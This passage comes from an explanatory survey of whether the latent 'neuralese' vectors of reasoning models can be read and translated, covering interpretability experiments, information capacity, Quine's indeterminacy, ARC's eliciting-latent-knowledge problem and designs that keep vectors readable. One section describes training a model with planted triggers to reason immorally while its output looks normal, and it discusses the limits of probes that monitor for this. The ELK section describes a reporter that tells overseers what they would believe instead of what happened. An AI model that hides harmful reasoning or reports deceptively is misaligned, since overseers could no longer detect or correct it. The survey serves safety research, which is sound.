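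They then tested whether the model used these numbers. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average of vectors from other problems made no difference if those problems had the same intermediate result, but lowered accuracy if they had a different one. Replacing the other vectors this way had no effect. When they gave the fifth vector a different number, the model produced the answer that followed from the new number much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The question still implied the original answer, which the model could partly work out without the vectors.

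To deal with this, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original vectors brought accuracy back to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well. This is the best evidence so far for a reading of neuralese. The number that the lens shows is in the vector, and in this test it accounts for nearly all of what the vectors contribute to the answer. The other vectors mostly gave low-probability words that were hard to interpret.

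Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for entire solutions in a broader set of word problems. In one example, Carmen solves 3 crosswords that take 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus that take 5 minutes each. Coconut's vectors gave 30, then 40, then 70, in the order a person would probably calculate them. To automate the search, they took the ten most likely tokens for each vector and checked whether the numbers in a known solution appeared in an order in which they could be calculated.

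For Coconut on GPT-2, this method found the reference solution in 54 per cent of the problems that the model answered correctly. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the researchers accepted other valid solutions, and to 93 per cent when they also let the numbers going into a step come from the question. The other three models reached 65 to 71 per cent by that last standard, but only 8 to 17 per cent when those numbers could not come from the question. Their vectors evidently hold the results of steps more often than the numbers that go into those steps. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length, and found at least one in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases.

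The search did not require plus or times signs because they rarely turned up in the vectors, so someone who reads "30, 40, 70" has to guess that the model added the first two numbers. The search also needs an answer key, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

Their second method works without one. It takes the most likely whole number from each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. For 30, one candidate is 10 × 3. To test this candidate, the method changes the question so that each crossword takes 11 minutes, then checks whether the vector now gives 33. Each step gets three such tests. On 460 problems, when Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the method found a solution 93 per cent of the time if each step had to pass one test, 84 per cent if it had to pass two, and 67 per cent if it had to pass all three.

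Wrong answers yielded a verified solution less often than correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points. An auditor could therefore treat the lack of a readable solution as a sign that the answer may be wrong. But because this method changes the question and not the vectors, it can give strong evidence that a vector follows the result of 10 × 3, but only weaker evidence that the model uses that vector in the next step.

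### The same readings without feedback

Aswal and colleagues found readable intermediate results in models that do not feed their vectors back. On arithmetic, the version with pause tokens had more of these results than CODI did. Like CODI, an ordinary model with written reasoning alternated between positions that contain an intermediate result and positions that do not. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less closely for later steps.

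The readings may still be correct, since a model could also compute an intermediate result at the position of a pause token. But the finding suggests that a model isn't necessarily using its feedback loop as a notepad just because a lens can read numbers from it. The researchers removed these positions to test whether the models needed them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8k, in per cent.

| Model | With its vectors or pause tokens | Without them |
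|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut and CODI clearly depended on their vectors, and the model with pause tokens depended much less on its extra positions. Surprisingly, the model in the last row did better without its vectors. Its mixed training may have included complete written solutions throughout, so it could perhaps write out the steps when it had no vectors.

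Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on a different question while inserting activations from its run on the original question at chosen positions. In Coconut and CODI, restoring all the vectors together did more to bring back the original output than restoring anything else, including the question. Removing the most sensitive directions from the vectors lowered accuracy, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. A translator might therefore need to read only a small part of each vector. Aswal and colleagues do not know what those directions represent. They suggest checking them with a J-lens, but also cite work by Bhatia, Blank and Nanda in which interventions did not support the strategy suggested by a J-lens.

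### Models with billions of parameters

Two studies of larger models come to opposite conclusions. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five continuous thoughts, then swapped the vectors between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9 per cent with vectors from the same question and 61.0 per cent with vectors from other questions. When they swapped written reasoning instead, its score fell from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent. Across the four models, swapping vectors changed 8 to 23 per cent of answers, while swapping text changed 53 to 75 per cent.

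Zhang and colleagues call the vectors uninterpretable placeholders, which fairly describes the vectors in the models they trained. But they taught those models to reason in vectors on ProntoQA, one of the puzzles that Coconut can solve without its vectors, so the training did little to make the models rely on them. Many MMLU questions also test knowledge more than reasoning. The result shows that vectors can easily go unused in models of this size, not that they cannot carry reasoning.

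Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, claim that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors for each step, then fitted a linear map from this average to the model's activation at the end of the same step when written out. The map brought the two much closer, raising their cosine similarity by 0.61. But the average and the activation came from the same question, so the map could have done fairly well using only information about the question.

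Their interventions give less support to the claim than they suggest:

| Intervention | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7 |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7 |
| Turn an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5 |
| Adjust an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1 |
| Insert the vectors from another problem | 2.5 |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0 |

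Almost nine in ten answers stayed the same when every vector was removed, so these models could evidently do most of the necessary computation elsewhere. The two adjustments had larger effects, but the researchers chose the direction of each to favour a particular answer. These effects show that a vector can steer the model, but not what the vector represented before the change.

Chang and colleagues also used their findings to improve the models without further training. One method, for example, moves the vectors towards the positions that the linear map predicts for written steps. The gains were consistent but small, between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The largest was for Qwen3-8B with Coconut, which rose from 50.4 to 52.2 per cent on GSM8k, about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. If the vectors were already accurate records of the reasoning, a correct method for editing them should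 have produced larger gains, unless the model barely used them.

### Inside a looped transformer

Huginn, the looped transformer, learned to loop while learning to predict ordinary text, so its training didn't involve turning written solutions into vectors. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked it short arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and made it answer immediately. They ran it for 16 loops and read the activations with the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which passes an activation through Huginn's last two layers before turning it into words.

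The two lenses often gave incompatible readings of the same activation. After the first of the four repeated layers, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, while the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". After the last, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. Anyone who had tried only one lens at one layer might have concluded that Huginn's activations had nothing to do with arithmetic. Lu and colleagues suggest that the last layer is unusual because its output goes to both the next loop and the final layers, and the two may need it in different forms.

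They then chose the most readable repeated layer for each lens and looked at 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model working step by step should favour 6 first and 7 later. In Huginn, the intermediate and final answers both rose quickly during the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The two changed places at around the sixth loop in most examples, which might mean that the model was reconsidering its answer, but nobody has tested this.

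This is weak evidence against readable reasoning in looped models, because Huginn hardly seems to reason without words. It got only 19 per cent of the short arithmetic questions right. Without written steps, it solved 3.1 per cent of GSM8k problems with 4 loops, 4.9 per cent with 32 and 4.6 per cent with 256, compared with 25 to 38 per cent with written steps. The 67 questions may also have been so easy that one or two loops were enough. Lu and colleagues accept that latent reasoning could be present in a form their lenses miss, and they did not alter any activations to test for it.

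### After reinforcement learning

Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for results and could lead it to use its vectors differently. Kshirsagar (2026) tested this in *The Weight of Silence* with a chess-playing version of Qwen3-14B. The model first learned to explain a position in five written sections before choosing a move. Coconut's staged training then replaced the first two sections with four vectors and left the other three in words. Finally, reinforcement learning penalized illegal moves and rewarded legal ones according to their quality.

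On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to none. The model matched the best move about 10 per cent of the time throughout, roughly what random legal moves would achieve, so it didn't become a stronger player. Kshirsagar then tried several replacements for the four vectors. The table gives the percentage of legal moves, from a separate run in which the trained model scored 58 instead of 61.

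| What the model received in place of its vectors | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors, unchanged | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The content of the vectors made no measurable difference, before or after. Only replacing them with zeros caused a collapse, probably because the model had never received such an input. The vectors also contained little information about the board. A J-lens correctly predicted the next chess piece in the model's written reasoning about 94 per cent of the time, but it produced nothing coherent from the vectors. Vectors from different boards pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99).

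Kshirsagar concludes that the benefit of latent training lies in the model's weights, not in reasoning in its vectors. The experiment gives stronger evidence against the vectors as the source of the benefit than for the weights. The model still wrote three sections of its explanation, so the improvement could have come from better written reasoning. Kshirsagar also found that 86 per cent of the change in the weights was in the feed-forward parts of the network, but this doesn't show what the change does. The reward also couldn't shape the vectors directly, because the training signal reached only the words after them. A second run made this possible by sampling a token at each of the four positions. Only 50 per cent of the moves in this run were legal, though Kshirsagar notes that the method uses a biased estimate of the training signal, so the vectors' content might still have been useful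 with better training.

The result was different for Switch, a mathematics model described in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026). Switch can alternate between text and vectors, and learns through reinforcement learning when to do so. This training roughly halved how often it switched to vectors, and made its answers more accurate when it did. According to Kshirsagar, who compares the two models, Switch was tested on problems it had already solved with the help of its vectors. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length lowered accuracy from 100 to 90.5 per cent, skipping them lowered it to 81.0, and replacing them with zeros lowered it to 33.3.

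The drop of 9.5 points suggests that Switch made some use of what its vectors contained. The effect is small, however, and all three figures would fit a sample of only 21 problems. The tests also began with problems on which the normal model scored 100 per cent, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The evidence about what the vectors contained is weaker still, because it comes from a logit lens reading at the first vector, which the study warns against taking as a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning.

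### Detecting harmful reasoning

A safety monitor that can detect when a model is reasoning about something harmful may not need to decode everything in the model's vectors. Ramjee tested this on the GPT-2 version of Coconut, using 12,000 short stories about social situations. GPT-4o wrote one moral and one immoral chain of reasoning for each story. Ramjee then trained the model to choose between them based on two trigger tokens in the prompt. The first trigger was meant to make the model reason immorally without showing it, and the second to let that reasoning affect the output.

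| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning used in training | Moral outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2 |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7 |
| Second only | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4 |

The second row is the dangerous case, because the output looks normal. Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of the six vectors to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. Ramjee then tested the probes on a comparison they had not seen in training, between prompts with only the first trigger and prompts with neither. The probe on the first vector scored 97.2 per cent on the original comparison and 89.4 per cent on the new one. Probes on later vectors did much worse on the new comparison, and the probe on the sixth scored 58.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That probe still scored 88.7 per cent on the original comparison.

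Ramjee interprets this as planning followed by suppression, in which the model begins to reason immorally and then moves towards an acceptable output. On this reading, a monitor should concentrate on the early vectors. But in both comparisons, every prompt that the probes had to flag contained the first trigger, and none of the others did. The probes might therefore have detected a trace of the trigger itself, which could also be strongest in the first vector and fade afterwards. The experiment also does not show that the vectors caused the immoral outputs, because the model could still attend to both triggers in the prompt when it wrote its answer. Exchanging the vectors between prompts with and without the first trigger would help to settle this.

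Even if the 89.4 per cent figure is right, it would be too low for a monitor that looks for rare events. If one prompt in a thousand led to harmful reasoning, and the probe missed harmful cases at the same rate as it flagged harmless ones, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. The method also needs labelled examples. Ramjee had them because the harmful reasoning was planted, and acknowledges that misalignment that develops without a planted trigger may look different.

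### How far the evidence reaches

The most readable models learned from written solutions, which may be why people can read them. Coconut's vectors replace written steps, and the network that computes CODI's vectors also learns to write the solution, so that network already has a way to represent "8" as a step towards 24. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this as a possible explanation for their own results, and expect lenses to work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. But training on written steps doesn't guarantee a readable method, as the multiplication network of Bai and colleagues shows.

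Huginn is the natural comparison because it learned without such solutions, and its vectors were harder to read. But it was also much worse at arithmetic without words, so its vectors could have been hard to read because of a lack of reasoning as easily as because of an unfamiliar way of representing it. A fair comparison would need two models that solve problems equally well in their vectors, only one of which learned from written steps.

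It is also unclear how readability changes with model size. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, the share of Coconut's answers with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points between GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, while CODI's changed by no more than 8. Coconut's fall may be due more to training than to size, because their Coconut version of Llama scored 35.7 per cent on GSM8k, compared with 45.3 per cent in earlier work.

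The lenses are also well suited to arithmetic. Its intermediate results are often single tokens, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe restricted their second method to problems where every number was a single token. They could also predict exactly how each result should change when they altered the question. A plan to deceive someone has no single token, and nobody could work out in advance how its vectors should change if the prompt were slightly altered.

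Many of these models could answer without their vectors, but an auditor would care most about a model that could not. Such a model might be easier to read in one respect, because its vectors would have to contain the information the later steps need. But if it had learned through reinforcement learning alone, nothing would favor storing that information in a form that resembles words. None of these experiments includes a model that both depends heavily on its vectors for long reasoning and learned to use them without written examples.

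## Could some internal states have no faithful translation?

If researchers could not read a model's neuralese vectors, their methods might be too weak, or the vectors might have no faithful translation. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post about the safety of latent reasoning, suggests that most neuralese vectors may have no compact and faithful equivalent in natural language. A vector might hold too much information for a readable text, or something that people have no words for. Several incompatible translations might also fit the evidence equally well.

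### How much fits in one vector

A token carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, roughly as much as 3,950 tokens.

A model is unlikely to use all of this capacity. If two vectors differ only in the last binary digits of their numbers, later layers respond to both in almost the same way, so the model can't use those digits to store information. The model must also have learned to extract the information a vector contains.

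In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze a language model, put a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector's numbers until the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly. Because a model can guess part of most texts without help, they also calculated what the vector added:

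C = H(text) − H(text | vector)

H is the number of bits needed to specify the text to the model, first without the vector and then with it. The table gives the length in tokens of the longest text each model could recover, and the average gain for passages from books.

| Model | Passages from books | Random words | Gain from the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 |
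| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

The largest model's vector has 4,096 numbers, so the gain was about 7 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Capacity depends heavily on training, since Llama-3.2-1B's gain was almost three times that of Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors are the same length. Familiarity with the text made little difference. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave nearly the same results as old books, and random words gave a gain of 4,541 bits with Llama-3.1-8B. Each model seems able to recover a text of any length from one vector, provided the text's total unpredictability to the model stays within that model's fixed limit.

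These figures could be too high for neuralese, because Kuratov and colleagues tuned each vector separately for its text. A model that has to produce a vector in one forward pass may fit far less text into it. Earlier systems that computed such vectors directly could compress only about ten tokens into each one without loss. The figures could also be too low, because none of the models in the table had been trained to reason in vectors, and one that had might use more of each vector's capacity.

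In the books, 4,866 bits corresponded to about 1,094 tokens that the model could not have predicted, or 4.4 bits per token. At that rate, a full description of one such vector would take about 1,100 tokens of ordinary prose. Anthropic's NLA writes fewer than 500, enough for about 2,200 bits, so it would have to leave out more than half of such a vector's information, however well it was trained. Fully translating 1,000 such vectors in a row would take 1.1 million tokens, about nine times the length of *The Hobbit*.

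That is a very long text, but a person could consult parts of it, and another model could search or summarise it. Much of it might also be unnecessary, because in the experiments with CODI a single intermediate result accounted for nearly all of what the vectors contributed to the answer. Capacity is therefore a good reason to expect short translations to be incomplete, but not to expect them to be false. Length is also not the only obstacle to reading, since a printout of the 4,096 numbers would be complete but wouldn't explain what they mean.

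### Concepts without words

*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that tokens are sparse in the space of possible vectors, so a concept useful to a model may lie far from any word. Combining words solves part of this problem. Sequences of about 300 tokens would be enough to give each of the 2⁴⁸⁶⁶ states in Llama's measured budget its own label. But people may lack the concepts they would need to understand those labels.

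Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and the three researchers think people still don't understand the general idea behind it. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "courthouse" or "houseboat".

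Some states may be hard to understand from prose but easier to understand from a drawing, even if every part of them has a name. A model turning five irregular shapes at once could hold all their positions in one vector. A text could list the angle and coordinates of every corner, but a reader would still struggle to see whether two shapes were about to collide. A drawing would show this immediately. A translation can include images, and a model that can produce them could in principle draw such a state. A vector that holds several search paths at once would similarly be easier to read as a diagram.

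### Teaching grandmasters

The best evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. They compared its activations along the line of play it preferred with those along worse lines it had considered, and searched for a direction v that scored higher throughout the preferred line:

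minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every move t

The vectors z⁺ come from the preferred line and the vectors z⁻ from a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the direction v simple by setting many of those entries to zero.

They rejected most of the directions they found. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, and trained it on examples. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games explained them too well. At those rates, fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

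Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying (%) | After studying (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

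All four players improved, but the sample was small. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three stages. The percentages fit 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, which would mean the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and because all four players studied AlphaZero's lines, we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. Studying also didn't always help. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space while a pawn down, but missed it in another puzzle on the same theme after studying.

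The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, not definitions. Schut and colleagues accept that communicating such concepts may require new language, and they avoided the problem by relying on expert players to generalise. Even so, the players could explain much of what they saw in ordinary chess terms. In one position, a grandmaster chose a natural square for a bishop, while AlphaZero chose one where the opponent would want to chase it away with a pawn. The grandmaster then explained that AlphaZero's move was clever because it provoked the pawn move, which gave White a target to attack. Many of the concepts seem to have been unusual combinations of familiar ideas, which are much easier to translate than ideas with no human counterpart.

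This doesn't show that people could learn every concept AlphaZero uses. Many of the discarded directions were probably noise or applied to only one position, but some may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and an auditor who reads a model's reasoning about biology or finance may not know the subject as well as the pupils knew chess.

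### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining a new word when a model's concept has no name. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. In one experiment, Google's Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word to capture the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Gemma's answers then received an average score of 3.8 from Gemma itself when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma also refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was bad in this sense, from which the researchers could learn that it gives refusals low scores.

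Researchers can then ask the model what such a word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and had another model summarise Gemma's explanations of them. They then replaced each new word in the prompt with its summarised explanation and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples this closed. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap, the explanations 83 per cent, and the first synonym Gemma suggested 25 per cent.

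An explanation can pass this test and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant an answer should be a single sentence. A person would not guess that "lack" means brevity, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

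The explanation of a word for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, so it worked better than the word itself. But the version quoted in the paper is a request for random words, strings of characters and unfinished sentences. Following it would certainly produce wrong answers, although it contains no instruction to answer wrongly. An English translation of neuralese can therefore have the same effect as the vector without giving the reader the same idea.

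### Quine's rival manuals

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translators could face a deeper problem, because incompatible translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers of a language do, and no further fact would make one of them correct. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without dictionaries or interpreters. People say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit parts" fits the same occasions, since those parts are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could do so in a way that fits either reading.

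The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* separates this argument's claim that the reference of single terms, such as "gavagai", is not fixed from its claim that translation manuals can disagree about the meaning of whole sentences. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), both claims assume that observable behaviour is the only evidence available to anyone who uses or hears a language.

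Researchers who study a neural network have far more evidence than that. They can record every activation, rerun the same computation, and change one part of it to see what happens. This rules out many bad translations, but not every rival. Suppose a model computing 17 × 24 stores a pattern that one manual translates as 340, then performs a step that it translates as "add 68". A rival manual translates the pattern as 350 and the step as "add 58". Both predict the answer 408. If researchers insert the pattern that the first manual translates as 350, the model answers 418, which is 350 + 68. The rival manual translates the inserted pattern as 360, and 360 + 58 is also 418. As long as the rival makes matching changes everywhere, no experiment can distinguish the two. The altered NLA that swapped 340 and 350 in its descriptions escaped detection in the same way.

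Researchers can make the rival manual harder to defend. If the same pattern appears when the model reads "340" in a document and when it is about to write "340", the manual's defenders have to claim that the model adds ten to every number it reads and subtracts ten from every number it writes. Language models learned from human text, so their internal patterns have many such connections to ordinary words. Quine would not have considered this decisive. He later argued that even the complete truth about the physical world would not settle which translation is correct. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes the more moderate view that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high.

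The remaining indeterminacy seems harmless for safety. If two translation manuals agree on what a model will do in every situation, and after every possible edit, they differ about as much as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and an auditor can use either one. The danger comes from translations that agree in every case researchers have tested but disagree in one they haven't, such as "the model wants to help" and "the model wants to appear helpful". More evidence could distinguish those two, so choosing between them is an ordinary scientific problem, though possibly a very hard one.

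### Translating the model or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a problem of this kind. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. But a thief could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would look just as good. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get it to report that information.

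The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra piece of network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People can supply the right answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor knows into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, for example, and the reporter would look up the diamond's coordinates and answer "in the robber's bag".
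- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the camera shows a diamond and the tampering is too subtle to notice, it answers that the diamond is safe.

The two give the same answers in all the simple cases, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. If people make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

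Activation verbalizers face a similar risk. If an oracle solves 17 × 24 in its own way, or an NLA repeats the kind of guess it learned in its warm start, the output describes what an outside observer would expect the model to be thinking.

Access to the predictor's internal state does not by itself solve the problem posed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), because the reporter already has that access. The simulator can read the state and ignore everything except the forecast video. Some people proposed rewarding reporters whose answers respond to changes in the state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this proposal by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe. Its answers would change whenever the state did, but they would not convey what the state represents.

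In a more specific test, researchers could find the part of the state that changes when tampering is obvious, switch it on while keeping the forecast video the same, and check whether the reporter now mentions tampering. A plain human simulator would give the same answer as before, and a reporter that picks stories at random would rarely give the predicted one. But this test works only for kinds of tampering that researchers can already recognise. For a method no one has thought of, they would have to trust that the reporter still works the same way.

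ARC's problem is therefore different from Quine's, because the diamond is either in the vault or it isn't, and only one reporter is right. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's contest announcement, assumes that the predictor's model of the world can be mapped onto a person's, even if the two divide up the world very differently. But a search for any mapping that fits the training answers may find the wrong one.

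### Do different networks think alike?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, networks of many kinds come to represent the world in the same way. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, there is less reason to fear that each network develops its own alien concepts.

The most striking support comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which a method called vec2vec translated between models that turn a text into a single vector. Vec2vec is trained on a million vectors from each model, with the two sets made from different texts, and learns to convert both sets into a shared space and back out. Training rewards it when converted vectors resemble real ones from the target model, when converting a vector to the other model's space and back roughly recovers the original,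 and when vectors that were close together stay close together.

To test it, Jha and colleagues converted a vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the target model came from the same text. It did 82 to 100 per cent of the time between models built on different base networks, while guessing would almost never succeed. The highest cosine similarity between a converted vector and its target was 0.92, but that pair of models was so compatible that the right text could be found without conversion. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the success rate ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the models. For CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

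This weakens the objection that neuralese cannot be translated without parallel texts, at least when both sides are vectors. Once the vectors for a set of emails had been converted into the space of a known model, an existing program could recover some information, in English, about as many as 80 per cent of the emails. But each vector was made to represent a text that someone had written, and recovering that text is much easier than explaining an intermediate step in reasoning that was never in words. Jha and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

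Evidence of convergence between more different models is weaker than it first appeared. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the models even if their representations are unrelated. Longer vectors offer more room for chance resemblance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. As a correction, they shuffle one model's data so that the items no longer correspond, find the score c that chance alone would rarely exceed, and rescale the real score s:

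calibrated score = max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

With s = 0.30 and c = 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.07. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. What remained was agreement about neighbours. For each item i, they list its k nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the average overlap:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

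With 1,001 items and k = 10, chance would give an overlap of 1 per cent. Language and vision models matched significantly more often than chance on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. When all the items in each model are joined by the shortest possible network of links, more capable models have more links in common. This trend is much weaker when the links must also have similar lengths. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting results to different standards of agreement, and concludes that a model's objective and training procedure determine which standards it reliably meets.

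Agreement between models about how states relate to each other would be quite useful for translating neuralese. If an unfamiliar state lies near the states for "forgery" and "excuse" in several models, a translator has a reasonable idea of its topic. But the distances between states, which may show how confident a model is or whether it is holding 340 or 350, agree least across models. The comparisons also cover only how models represent texts, images and videos that people made or chose, so they provide little evidence about the vectors a model might develop for its own use under reinforcement learning.

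Two models can also share a meaning that no person would recognise, as when "lack" meant brevity to both Gemma and Gemini. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen as machines surpass people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. AlphaZero supports a less pessimistic view, because earlier research found many human chess concepts inside it even though it learned without human games. The convergence results are a good reason to expect much of a model's reasoning to overlap with human concepts. But grandmasters still had to study the AlphaZero concepts that did not overlap, and one grandmaster apparently did not learn one of them.

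## Can models be built so that their vectors stay readable?

Developers can train a model so that its vectors correspond to text, or keep its long reasoning in text to begin with, rather than let it develop its own way of reasoning in vectors and then try to translate the result. Researchers have tried several versions of the first approach. These make vectors easier to read, but a readable vector can still have little effect on the answer.

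### A written step for each vector

Coconut and CODI let a vector contain anything that helps the model reach the answer. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this freedom can make training fail. A GPT-2 version of Coconut generally became more accurate as latent steps were added, up to four, but with five its accuracy collapsed to 12.5 per cent. The collapsed model's vectors were nearly identical. Numbers could still be read from them with a lens, but hardly any operators such as plus and minus.

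Their remedy is a decoder, a second language model that has to write one step of the solution from one vector. For the egg problem, the first vector would have to yield "3 × 12 = 36" and the second "36 − 5 = 31". The training minimises

L = −λ₁ Σₖ Σₜ log p_dec(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,<ₜ) − λ₂ Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, z₁, …, z_K, a<ₜ)

where zₖ is the k-th vector, yₖ,ₜ is token t of the k-th written step, x is the question and a is the answer. The first term's error passes back through the decoder into the reasoning model, which learns to produce vectors that the decoder can read. The finished model answers without the decoder, so readability adds nothing to the running cost. An auditor can keep the decoder and use it to read the vectors.

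The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

| Model and design | Without the decoder's training | With it | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

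The decoder made every model more accurate as well as making its vectors easier to read. With GPT-2, Coconut became more accurate than written reasoning while using fewer than half as many tokens. Wei and colleagues describe their method as closing the gap on larger models, but at 8 billion parameters written reasoning was still 7.6 points ahead.

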